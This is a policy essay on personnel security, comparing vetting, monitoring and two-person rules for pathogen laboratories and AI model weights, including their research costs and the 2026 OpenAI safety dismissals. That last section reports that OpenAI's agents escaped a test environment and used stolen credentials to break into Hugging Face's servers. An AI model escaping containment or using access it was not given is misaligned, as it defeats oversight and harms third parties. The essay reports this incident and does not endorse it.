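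There is little direct evidence on how often staff conceal their problems, since successful concealment goes undetected. Ivins left his psychiatric history off his medical forms, which is consistent with the objection, but a man with a past like his might have done so under any rules. Staff may also overestimate the danger of disclosure. Winkie (2023), in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*, calls the belief that people lose their clearances for getting treatment a "pervasive myth". But the myth may discourage disclosure almost as much as a harsh rule would, because people act on what they expect to happen.

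Pedersen (2026), in *Agencies have a new question to answer about employee misconduct*, explains that new federal rules could give agencies another way to act on misconduct that continuous vetting uncovers. This seems fair for serious misconduct, but staff may be less frank with a system that can lead to discipline as well as a decision about access.

Even a delay in resolving an alert can act as a punishment. According to Jamison, a contractors' representative told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new jobs or programs. People can lose an opportunity this way before anyone has decided that they did anything wrong, and the great majority of alerts may be minor.

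#### Confidential help, temporary removal and appeals

Defenders of monitoring can reply that disclosure need not lead to punishment. The official who described the 2021 case encouraged people with money problems to tell their security manager before the system raised an alert. According to Joint Base San Antonio, she said they would most likely receive some kind of help. An employee who believes this has a reason to report a debt early, while it is still small enough to fix.

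Staff would find an offer of help easier to believe if it came from someone who doesn't control their access. An AI company could let staff talk to a doctor or counsellor who tells the security team only whether to pause someone's access, not why. Confidentiality would need an exception for threats to other people. Without one, a company could repeat the worst failure in the Ivins case, when his counsellor's warning about poison never reached anyone who controlled his access.

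Temporary removal also has to be temporary in practice. An AI company could copy the opt-out that select agent laboratories offer and let researchers give up access to the weights for a few weeks on request, with the same pay and a guarantee that they will get access back. If it also removed access routinely between projects, colleagues would have no reason to wonder why someone had lost theirs. The company would need to reserve involuntary suspension for serious alerts. If it suspended people for every alert and took as long as the Department of Homeland Security to review them, researchers would lose access for an average of 13 days, mostly over trivial matters.

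Independent review is worth having even when the investigators are experienced. Before the Pentagon can deny or revoke a contractor's clearance, its Office of Hearings and Appeals reviews the written reasons. Over a year, the office reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90, about one in 11, as factually or legally inaccurate, according to minutes from NISPPAC (2026), a federal committee on industrial security. A private company that skipped this step would probably make at least as many mistakes, and the affected employees might never learn what the mistakes were.

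A company can undermine its monitoring program by measuring it badly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers treat a low number of flagged staff, together with thorough vetting and strong deterrence, as evidence that insider risk is under control. But the number would also be low if the software detected nothing or if staff had stopped reporting. A manager who had to keep it low would have a reason to discourage reports. The company would learn more by staging a few thefts to see whether anyone noticed, and by using anonymous surveys to ask staff whether they would report their own mistakes.

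These protections are for employees who are ill, in debt or frightened and have not yet done anything wrong. Such employees far outnumber committed spies, whom the protections would not persuade to confess. The same paper accepts that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk from foreign agents. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026), a review of policy on research that others could misuse, similarly argues that surveillance alone is not enough against laboratory insiders and that screening for them can become discriminatory. Zhang classes the review's own recommendations on insiders as extrapolation from related evidence and case studies, and the same is true of most advice on monitoring staff.

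## Two-person rules for pathogens and model weights

Vetting and monitoring depend on identifying which colleague is dangerous. A two-person rule limits what anyone can do alone, including people nobody has reason to suspect.

For the rule to work, both people must be authorized to take part in the sensitive act, because otherwise a thief could bring an accomplice. Each must also understand the act well enough to notice if the other person does something wrong. A guard who watches a microbiologist move liquid between tubes probably can't tell whether it is the right liquid. Finally, it must be impossible for either person to finish the act alone. If an engineer can copy a file today and get a signature tomorrow, requiring the signature won't stop a theft.

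The US military developed the two-person rule for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In Minuteman missile launch centres, two officers had to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule suits a launch, which takes seconds and follows a procedure both officers have memorized. It suits an anthrax experiment less well, because the work can take hours and the second scientist may never have done it before.

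The second person can either be in the room or approve requests on a computer. Someone in the room may see things that nobody would put in a request, such as a vial going into a pocket, but their attention will wander. With digital approval, software can block a command until both people have signed it, but the approver sees only what the request describes. AI companies can use both methods, but laboratories mostly have to rely on presence because software can't stop a scientist from handling an open vial.

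### Second people in pathogen laboratories

When APHIS wrote its 2012 rules for Tier 1 agents, it rejected a proposal to require paired access and video monitoring. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, lists the extra requirements imposed instead. The closest to a two-person rule is that only people the responsible official has specifically approved can enter outside normal hours. That requirement might have led someone to ask about Bruce Ivins's nights alone in the laboratory, but an official can still approve a person to work alone. Cameras were also optional, according to the federal *Security FAQ's*, archived in 2012.

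Some laboratories adopted the rule voluntarily. *How to fix biosecurity?* (Katsnelson, 2008) reported that the Southern Research Institute, a contract research organisation, used it alongside guards and cameras. The institute had tightened its security after it accidentally shipped live anthrax to a California laboratory in 2004. Boston University planned to use the rule in a high-containment laboratory it was building.

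Rutgers professor Richard Ebright told Katsnelson that a two-person rule and cameras in work areas would "in all likelihood" have prevented the 2001 anthrax letters. Whether he is right depends on how much of the work the sender did in the laboratory.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, examined that question in *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program* (2009). Its task force thought a second person would very likely notice someone preparing a pathogen as a weapon, because that takes unusual equipment and steps. But it doubted that the rule would stop someone from taking a trace to grow elsewhere, even if the second person was honest. Ebright's claim is therefore plausible if the sender prepared the spores at Fort Detrick, as prosecutors believe. It is much weaker if a thief takes a trace and does the rest of the work in a garage, which the task force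 considered feasible.

The task force also had practical objections. Most laboratories are too cramped for an observer to watch a colleague's hands continuously, and a thief can see when the observer looks away. Covering every procedure and room could require up to four available people for each. All of them would need to join the military's reliability program and get vaccinated, so the rule would increase the number of insiders it was meant to control.

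#### What the Army did after 2008

After Ivins died, the Army began reviewing how its laboratories worked with dangerous pathogens. In early 2009 his former laboratory halted research and began checking its stocks against its database. The Scientist's *Security woes halt Army research* reports that the laboratory's commander, Colonel John Skvorak, wrote in a memo that the probability of finding vials not listed in the database was "high". Requiring a second person to be present does little to protect vials that the laboratory does not know it has.

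The laboratory later relied heavily on electronic observation. In a newly renovated suite for the deadliest pathogens, cameras filmed the scientists, colleagues could watch them through windows, and sensors registered when anyone entered, according to an Associated Press account excerpted in *Army gives reporters tour of Ft. Detrick (MD) infectious disease institute* (Siegel, 2011).

The Department of Defense's 2016 security standards did not require two people to be present for laboratory work, so a scientist approved for Tier 1 agents could work alone. Each site decided whether to use cameras based on its own risk assessment. The standards did require laboratories to review their entry logs every month and to record who removed an agent from long-term storage.

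#### The danger to the second person

The main objection to a two-person rule is that it puts a second person at risk. In 2008 the directors of all the major US biosafety level 4 laboratories, which have the highest level of containment and handle viruses such as Ebola, met to discuss a proposed two-person security rule. According to LeDuc, Holbrook and colleagues (2009), in *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory*, the directors agreed that video was better than requiring a second person.

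The proposed rule would sometimes require someone to enter containment just to watch, so an accident could hurt or infect two people instead of one. The directors also feared that the observer would be a distraction and that a scientist would rush if a colleague was waiting to leave. Joan Nichols, who oversaw containment policies at a laboratory in Galveston, Texas, also told Katsnelson that a scientist would rush if someone was waiting.

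The directors did not object to people working in pairs. On a typical day at least two people already work near each other, so a two-person rule would mostly matter in the evenings, at weekends, or when one person finishes early. The directors also saw good safety reasons to have two people present for handling monkeys, climbing ladders, moving heavy objects and training new staff.

LeDuc and colleagues' worry about rushing is reasonable, but they give no accident figures for laboratories with and without the rule. The directors would also have had to find and pay the extra staff. Their argument covers only a small part of the field. Ebright estimated in 2008 that about 15,000 people worked in some 400 laboratories one containment level down, where most people with access to agents such as anthrax worked. Antibiotics can treat anthrax if doctors give them early enough, so an observer there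 faces less danger than one beside an open tube of Ebola virus.

#### Watching by video

Remote video lets a second person watch without entering containment. According to LeDuc and colleagues, every level 4 laboratory in the country already had cameras that could follow someone around. Many freezers also recorded who opened them. A scientist can see when a colleague in the room turns away, but can't tell whether anyone is watching through a camera.

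The Defense Science Board's task force also preferred video, but only with major improvements. It judged that neither cameras nor two-person rules were effective as laboratories then used them. The screens were typically at a guard post, where people with no expertise in laboratory technique glanced at them occasionally. The directors thought their own camera staff knew security and emergency plans well, but that knowledge wouldn't necessarily help the staff recognise the wrong culture.

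Most laboratories kept their recordings for only 30 to 45 days. In the anthrax case, the FBI did not seize Ivins's flask until April 2004, long after any footage from September 2001 would have been gone.

The task force wanted laboratories to keep recordings longer and have a senior manager review random samples of each researcher's work every month, then discuss safety with the researcher. Someone knowledgeable would therefore watch the work, but usually after the event. Recorded video can deter a theft or help solve one, but it isn't a two-person rule, because the scientist can still complete the theft alone.

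The task force rated better use of video among the most effective improvements and put a two-person rule in the group that cost more and achieved less. Its members based these ratings on their judgement at the end of a six-week study and tested neither measure.

Cameras can record lab work without showing people's faces. Scientific American's *New Tracking Technologies Aim to Prevent Sloppy Handling at U.S. Biolabs* describes a camera at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that recorded staff inactivating pathogens. It showed only their hands and equipment, and the laboratory's manager said the team was fine with it. Such footage is good for checking a procedure, but it would not show where a vial went after it left the frame.

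Most laboratories should probably schedule Tier 1 work for hours when colleagues are already present, and have an expert review video of work done at other times. They should send in a dedicated observer only for work that could produce a weapon, where the task force thought observation was most likely to succeed.

### Dual authorization for model weights

A two-person rule is easier to enforce for model weights than for pathogens, because anyone who copies weights has to use a computer, and the second person doesn't risk an infection. Dual authorization, the computing version of the rule, is in the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. Thiergart and colleagues build on that catalogue in the SL5 draft.

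The draft lets each developer choose which commands need two people, but emphasises operations on the developer's most capable models and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one weight custodian, someone at the highest of the draft's five vetting levels, must take part in any operation on the weights. A developer's list should probably include copying weights out of their enclosure, approving new software to run inside it, and changing who has access. It should also include changes to the approval system itself, since an administrator who can switch that system off alone can bypass the two-person rule.

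This need not interrupt most research, since few tasks require reading out the full weights, as RAND found.

#### How to split a key

A developer can enforce the two-person rule with approval software or by splitting a cryptographic key. Approval software holds a command until a second person agrees, but whoever controls the software may be able to get around it. With a split key, the weights stay encrypted and no single person holds enough of the key to decrypt them.

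The cryptographer Adi Shamir published an elegant way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42. Treat it as the height at which a straight line starts, and choose a random slope, say 17. After one, two and three steps the line's height is 59, 76 and 93. Give one of these numbers to each of three custodians. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find where it started. The first two, for example, can calculate

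2 × 59 − 76 = 42.

A custodian acting alone knows only one point, and lines with any starting height can pass through it. Real systems use far larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so one share reveals nothing about the key. With three shares, the company can still decrypt its model if one custodian is ill or resigns.

Splitting a key between two custodians protects weights better in storage than in use. When the custodians combine their shares, the whole key exists on a machine, and whoever controls that machine might copy it. To reduce this risk, Thiergart and colleagues propose that AI chips keep their keys in a component the host computer can't read, and that they decrypt protected data only inside the chip.

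Split keys could also help protect weights in transit. The SL5 draft would require companies to move large files between isolated sites on encrypted drives. A courier carrying such a drive would have a complete copy of the weights but couldn't decrypt it if two people who stay behind each hold a share of the key.

#### Two people in the room

Thiergart and colleagues also apply the rule to physical spaces. Two authorised people must be present at all times in "Red Zones", the hardened areas that contain the protected network. Anyone who isn't a custodian must be escorted by one.

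The draft does not expressly require both people to be custodians, so one custodian escorting a technician might satisfy the rule. If the technician can't tell maintenance from theft, the custodian is effectively unsupervised. Requiring two custodians would fix this, but a company might then have to promote many people to custodian to keep its Red Zones open. Those zones include every place from which staff can reach the protected network, which may mean offices as well as data centres.

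#### What developers say they do

At least two frontier developers have said publicly that they use some form of multi-party approval. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it required this for access to research storage containing model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic announced security measures that included two-party authorization for access to model weights.

Requiring approval for access is a weaker control than requiring approval for each action. If two colleagues give an engineer access to model weight storage for a week, the engineer may be able to copy files alone during that time. A more informative statement of a two-person rule would specify whether a second person must approve each copy and whether that person can see where the copy is going.

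### The chance of two bad custodians

Suppose a developer has 50 custodians, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being malicious, independently of the others. These numbers are hypothetical. The chance that at least one is malicious is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9 percent.

To find the chance that at least two are, subtract the chance that exactly one is:

1 − 0.999^50 − (50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49) ≈ 0.12 percent.

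The developer faces a risk of theft of about one in 20 if one person can steal the weights. The risk falls to about one in 840 if a theft takes two people, even on the pessimistic assumption that any two malicious custodians will find each other and cooperate.

The improvement from a two-person rule depends almost entirely on whether the two people's risks of compromise are independent. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one custodian will ask that person who else might accept an offer. Two custodians who are friends may share a grievance. In the 2004 bank robbery in Northern Ireland, the thieves took two managers' families hostage, so requiring two managers to open the vault would not have protected it.

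An honest approver can also fail to stop a harmful request. A junior engineer may not want to question the head of the team. An approver who has seen 500 harmless requests will probably stop reading them, and since nearly every request is harmless, this habit will seem to cause no problems until a harmful one arrives.

The table shows how quickly the benefit disappears. It assumes that a malicious custodian makes one attempt.

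| Hypothetical situation | Chance that a theft can go ahead |
|---|---|
| One custodian can act alone | 4.9 percent |
| Two must agree, and all 50 are independent | 0.12 percent |
| Two must agree, and a lone malicious custodian has a 10 percent chance of recruiting a colleague | 0.6 percent |
| Two must agree, but approvers wave through half of all requests | 2.5 percent |
| Two must agree, but the requester can choose an approver who never refuses | 4.9 percent |

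The last row suggests an inexpensive improvement: having the system choose the approver at random. If five of a malicious custodian's 49 colleagues approve everything, random selection reduces the custodian's chance of getting one of them from certainty to about 10 percent. The government's catalogue also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, although a patient insider can wait for a friend's turn. A developer can also send occasional test requests that should be refused, to find out which approvers read requests before approving them.

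### Less dependence on judging character

An approver only has to decide whether a particular request makes sense today, and can ask what it is for, whereas a vetting officer has to predict what someone might do years from now. The low base rate of dangerous insiders also does less harm here, because a false alarm only delays a legitimate request until someone explains it, and nobody has to label the requester a threat.

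The rule also works against motives that vetting can't foresee. It works whether a custodian wants money, resents a manager or is trying to protect a relative from a threat, as long as the second person is not under the same pressure.

Vetting still helps under a two-person rule, and each measure strengthens the other. If better vetting halves each custodian's chance of being malicious, the chance of at least one malicious custodian falls by about half, from 4.9 to 2.5 percent, while the chance of at least two falls by about three quarters, from 0.12 to 0.03 percent.

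### Where the rule fails

#### Routes around the approval

Dual authorization protects only the routes it covers. A company may guard the main copy of its weights but overlook a backup, or require two people for a manual transfer while letting an automated process move the same files without approval. Each new research tool can open another route. A company therefore needs an up-to-date list of every place where the weights exist and every account that can read them, and it should ask people outside the security team to look for omissions. The SL5 draft's physical limit on outgoing data is a useful backstop for any route missing from the list.

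The two-person rule does very little to protect knowledge of how a company built its model, because there is no way to require a second person's approval before an engineer talks to a friend. For this kind of knowledge, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) emphasises compartmentalisation, so that fewer people know the whole method.

#### Too many approvers

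With a large pool of approvers, someone is always available, but a thief has more people to recruit or deceive. Under the assumptions above, reducing the pool from 50 custodians to 10 would cut the chance of having at least two malicious ones by a factor of more than 25, to about 0.004 percent. But with only 10, illness and holidays become a problem, and tired custodians may approve requests to clear the queue.

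Requiring two approvers to each write a sentence on why a request is legitimate would probably be better than requiring more signatures. A third approver may assume that the first two have checked, and they may assume the same about the third.

#### Emergencies

Sometimes there is no time to find a second person. The government's catalogue advises organisations to consider this risk wherever public safety might require an immediate response. A scientist whose colleague has collapsed in a laboratory should be able to go in and help without waiting for a partner, and an engineer who sees weights leaving the network at night should be able to cut the connection alone.

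Most such conflicts disappear if the rule covers only acts that create danger. One person should be able to stop a transfer, lock a freezer or shut down a model, but restarting the transfer, reopening the freezer or releasing a copy of the model should require two. A malicious insider could still abuse the power to shut things down, but an interruption is usually much easier to reverse than a theft.

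Some emergencies will require one person to do something that normally takes two, such as restoring a system from a backup when nobody else is reachable. A company can allow this through an emergency override that alerts several people at once and expires quickly. Someone who wasn't involved should review every use, because an insider who knows about the override could stage an emergency. The override should never allow anyone to take the weights out of their enclosure, since it is hard to think of an emergency that would require someone to do that alone.

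## What vetting and monitoring cost research

A two-person rule takes up a second scientist's time, which a laboratory can measure in hours. Most of the other ways personnel security hinders research are harder to measure. Nobody records when it leads a microbiologist to study a different bacterium, or an engineer to keep quiet about a danger.

Even people who favour these programs accept that they are expensive. In 2013 the FBI funded a meeting where university officials and security experts compared their personnel programs, and three of its seven organisers worked for the bureau. The meeting's report, *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research* (Berger, Roderick and colleagues, 2014), concluded that the cost was high "both financially and in employee trust and confidence".

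### Output and money

The main attempt to measure the cost in pathogen research is a 2010 study by M. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They compared research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, which barred restricted persons and led to the FBI's security risk assessment. They excluded review articles and other papers that the laws would not have affected, and compared the number of papers with the funding for the work. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often causes hospital infections but is not a select agent, because anything that made all microbiology more expensive should have affected research on it too.

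Morse reports the averages in the table. The last column follows from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act* summarizes the result as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. The laws can't explain all of that increase, because research on the control organism also became more expensive. After adjusting for the control, the increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

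The same laws applied to anthrax and Ebola, and everyone who handled either needed the same FBI check, so the check alone can't explain why the cost of anthrax papers rose so much more. Part of the explanation may be that new funding after the anthrax letters drew in laboratories that had to buy equipment and train staff before they could publish.

Morse's objections to blaming the rules for the whole increase are sound, although Morse works for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the select agent program, and so has some reason to defend it. The study did not consider whether scientists had moved to more expensive kinds of research, such as animal experiments in high containment. Laboratory animals had also become more expensive, and universities were expecting researchers to pay more of their salaries out of grants.

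The study also can't separate the effects of the personnel rules from those of the other requirements, which include physical security, inventories and inspections. It came out two years before the government required suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents, so it contains no evidence about their effects. Research continued under the laws, and the number of papers published each year rose markedly after they took effect.

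Researchers complain more about other parts of the rules than about vetting. In a 2004–2005 survey by Sandia National Laboratories, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had used research funds to pay for required security upgrades. A 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a think tank, found that the main complaints were money, time, bureaucracy, the tedium of counting samples, and barriers to working with foreigners. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they considered the FBI's assessment the most effective part of the rules. Researchers who had already left the field because of the rules probably did not answer.

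#### The cost of the 2012 rule

The government did not have precise cost figures when it made suitability assessments compulsory. APHIS acknowledged that the rule might impose operational costs, particularly on institutions with Tier 1 agents, but its summary of those costs contains no dollar amount. It explained that information about the changes each site would need was not readily available when it proposed the rule. It offered some general observations in a separate regulatory impact analysis.

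APHIS described the benefits in similarly general terms, as a lower likelihood of an accidental or deliberate release and of the costs that would follow. That was probably unavoidable, since nobody can reliably estimate the cost of an attack that may never happen. As a result, neither the government nor critics could show whether the assessments were worth their cost.

One commenter warned of "unsustainable increases in cost" unless laboratories helped develop the guidance. APHIS replied that its general requirements let each institution comply in the most cost-effective way. It also removed agents from the list, including the Japanese encephalitis and camel pox viruses, partly to reduce the burden on researchers.

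Flexible rules also create work, because each institution has to work out how to apply them. Berger and colleagues found that administrators struggled to decide which information about a person mattered, since they had few authoritative sources on how to vet people. Some institutions had spent years developing personnel programs for other purposes, such as protecting primate research centres, and then had to revise them to fit the new rules.

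#### The cost to AI developers

No comparable study of AI developers appears to exist. Papers per million dollars would be a poor measure for these companies because they keep much of their research secret and spend so much on computers that almost any change in staff costs would be hard to detect.

The most visible effect so far is on engineers' time. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers from other work to improving its security infrastructure, though it needed those improvements whatever it decided about vetting. Extra security could also delay AI development and complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, according to the Reuters article on AsiaOne.

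### Recruitment

After the laws of 2001 and 2002, at least two prominent scientists announced they would give up select agent research rather than comply. Their announcements don't show how many people left or avoided the field.

After allowing for funding, Dias and colleagues found an influx of new scientists into research on live anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus after 2002, but no similar influx into research on the control organism. Many of the newcomers did not stay. Morse suggests that some may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. Morse also thinks that scientists who had already worked with these agents may have resented the new rules, while those who arrived later accepted them as normal.

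Morse reports that more than 13,000 people at over 400 sites had approval at the end of 2012. By the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 institutions had it. If the two counts are comparable, the number of people with access fell by about a third.

The number of people with approved access fell partly because agents were removed from the list, and perhaps also because institutions stopped giving access to staff who rarely used it. Having fewer insiders is one goal of a security program. But the total would also have fallen if good scientists had stayed away, and the government doesn't ask people why they never applied.

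Berger and colleagues warn that psychological tests could also deter qualified, trustworthy candidates who do not want to share their medical histories with an employer. They add that the traits that worry a security officer may be the ones that make someone creative and willing to take risks in research. This is plausible, but they offer it as a possibility and cite no study comparing the two sets of traits.

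#### Chinese-born scientists

The China Initiative, which the Department of Justice ran from 2018 to 2022, provides some of the clearest evidence that security measures can frighten harmless scientists. Its stated purpose was to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China, and several of those cases failed.

Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey in 2023 of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States.

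The survey is weak evidence about ordinary background checks. Thinking about leaving is much easier than leaving, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond. The China Initiative also threatened people with prison, whereas the threat from an AI company's vetting is losing a job or a level of access. The survey is more relevant to checks that single out one nationality, because people who have seen colleagues prosecuted over foreign contacts may not believe that a new questionnaire about foreign contacts is harmless.

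#### The share of AI researchers from abroad

AI developers have a lot to lose from such fears. Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security, which attributes the figure to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

A nationality rule would exclude a different share, because this figure includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents, and presumably Americans who took a degree abroad. It also covers the whole country, because the companies do not publish their own figures. The share of foreign staff among people who can copy model weights could be much higher or lower.

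Export licensing rules can discourage foreign researchers without banning them. If a job involves controlled technology, the employer may need a separate licence for each foreign employee and must include the person's CV in the application. The employer must keep that employee away from the controlled work until the government decides. A researcher with offers from several countries may prefer one where they can start immediately. The export-control letter to Anthropic in June 2026 also gave foreign staff reason to fear losing their access without warning.

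Just Security argues that driving these researchers away would help China, which recruits AI researchers from around the world, including people with no previous connection to it. Researchers who leave take their understanding of training methods with them, so a company that excludes a loyal employee to prevent a leak could give a competitor the same knowledge.

A company may sometimes be right to refuse someone from abroad, but it should count a mistaken refusal as a harm to its security, particularly when the person already knows how its models work.

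### Openness and speed

Compartmented access lets people open only the material they need for their own work. This limits what an insider can take, but it also keeps everyone else from finding other material.

An engineer whose training run keeps crashing can search every team's code in a shared repository, find that another group fixed the same fault last month, and copy the solution. If that group's code is in a closed repository, the search won't find it. The engineer can ask for access, but would first have to learn that the fix exists. The two teams may solve the same problem separately without ever finding out.

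Compartments also slow changes to shared tools. In a single repository, an engineer who rewrites a data-loading function can update every program that uses it and test them all together. If projects are closed, each owner has to make the change, and the engineer may not know which projects will break. Compartments may also let some security flaws survive longer, because fewer people can read the code and notice mistakes.

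Informal conversation is harder to replace than a shared repository. Researchers often learn something useful by describing a failed experiment to a colleague at lunch. If they aren't sure which projects the colleague is allowed to know about, they will probably talk about something else. A company can hold formal meetings between compartments, but whoever arranges them has to guess which teams could help each other.

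#### Evidence from pathogen laboratories

Pathogen research suggests that people can collaborate under strict rules, but more slowly. In telephone interviews, Dias and colleagues found that most respondents thought collaboration and the range of expertise in their field had increased after 2002. But respondents said the new rules' limits on sending organisms and entering laboratories had made joint work significantly slower and more tedious, especially with foreign partners. Nearly all complained about paperwork.

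Publication records only partly support this. More institutions took part in select agent research after the laws, and military laboratories worked with others more often. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In Sandia's earlier survey, over 20 percent of researchers said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate at home and abroad.

A pathogen laboratory can lock up its organisms and still publish most of its results, so researchers elsewhere can learn from its work. But when an AI company restricts its code and research notes, it restricts the knowledge itself. The evidence from pathogen laboratories may therefore understate how much compartments would hinder research at an AI developer.

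#### How waiting adds up

The time people spend waiting for access may matter more than the number of compartments. A company whose 500 engineers each needed something from another compartment twice a month would handle 12,000 requests a year. If each request took an hour of work, the company would lose the equivalent of about seven full-time engineers. If each took a working day, it would lose more than 50, about a tenth of the total.

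These numbers are hypothetical, and engineers can often do something else while they wait. But they are still a reason for a company to measure how quickly it answers requests. A quick answer from someone who understands the work also improves security, because engineers who wait for days will be tempted to borrow a colleague's login.

#### Speed against security

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI leaders won't trade speed for security, "even from our greatest national adversaries". He blamed the intensity of competition.

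OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, was responding to employees' complaints in general, not to DePue in particular. She said that protecting the company's technology, data and people was "a matter of national importance" and that its recent actions showed it "identifying risks and responding decisively". That does not quite answer DePue's point about what leaders would do when security and speed conflict, because a company can spend heavily on security and still refuse the measures that would slow its researchers down.

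DePue's view reasonably describes the incentives facing one company. If only one developer accepts delays, it may lose customers and staff to its rivals. If every developer had to accept the same delays, none would fall behind the others, although all might fall behind a foreign competitor that faced no such rules.

The argument also leaves out the damage a theft would do. A developer that gains three months by keeping everything open gains little if a rival then copies its methods. Executives may still undervalue this risk, because they can see a delayed product but may never learn about a theft.

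### Dissent

Security officers look for resentment towards managers, private contact with outsiders, and unusual interest in sensitive documents. A safety researcher who thinks the company is acting recklessly may show all of these signs while doing the job they were hired to do.

Reliability programs often give officials enough discretion to mistake a critic for a threat. The military's biological program allows officials to exclude people for a poor attitude towards the program. Its nuclear counterpart removed many people for "poor attitude", and the published totals don't separate those who neglected their duties from those who complained about how others did their jobs.

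Complicated rules create another opportunity for abuse. Many select agent researchers in the later survey worried that breaking a rule by accident would damage their careers. If almost everyone breaks some minor rule, a manager who wants to remove a critic can search for a violation by that person and report it truthfully. There seems to be no study of how often managers at pathogen laboratories have done this.

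#### The OpenAI dismissals

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. The dispute over the reasons shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell a security decision from retaliation.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and that Balesni also worked on the investigation.

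OpenAI says that its own investigation found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers. It first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the specific violations.

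In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had published an article about security concerns over OpenAI's Astra model.

Each of them describes a different reason for being dismissed:

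- Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that it told him this only verbally. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the investigation was under way.
- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's e-mail. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
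- Balesni blames a conflict between safety and the company's near-term interests. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. The letter says that Balesni kept managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone can break a rule about sensitive information while sincerely trying to make AI safer, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against people it finds troublesome. A well-intentioned leak can still do harm. Staff who work with outside evaluators have access to secrets and a legitimate reason to talk to outsiders, so it is fair for OpenAI to hold them to strict rules.

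OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more sensitive information or exposing itself to a lawsuit, but outsiders can't check its claim while it stays silent. The researchers' letter is detailed, but they wrote it to defend themselves against accusations that OpenAI has not set out in public.

In Wang's case, an access log could accurately record that her account had opened the executive's message, but not whether she had mistaken it for one of her own. Someone independent could settle much of that dispute by checking the delegated access, the request to remove it and the prompt report to the executive, all of which should be possible to verify.

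The dismissals came the same week OpenAI staff found the hidden recorder in a conference room. No published account connects the two events, but a company that has just found evidence of spying may be less tolerant of employees who share information informally, even for good reasons.

#### When the dismissals happened

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers, and OpenAI confirmed the dismissals that day. The researchers published their letter on 8 October and wrote that OpenAI had fired them "last week". Some reports wrongly give the impression that the dismissals took place on 9 October.

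On 9 October OpenAI defended the decision in a public post, saying it had parted ways with the researchers "last week", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The dismissals therefore happened no later than 1 October, most likely in the last days of September or on 1 October.

#### Whether the dismissals silenced anyone

Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that if normal conduct can become grounds for dismissal a month later, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang warned colleagues more bluntly that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

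The prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the three people OpenAI dismissed. No survey compares what OpenAI staff were willing to say before and after. If employees did become more cautious, outsiders might never know, because there would be no record of the concerns they kept to themselves.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Outside evaluators reduce that control only if employees can speak to them frankly. Employees who have to guess which answers might get them fired will probably give short ones.

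#### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, gives some AI staff specific whistleblower protection. As enacted, it bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who made the report informed about what happens.

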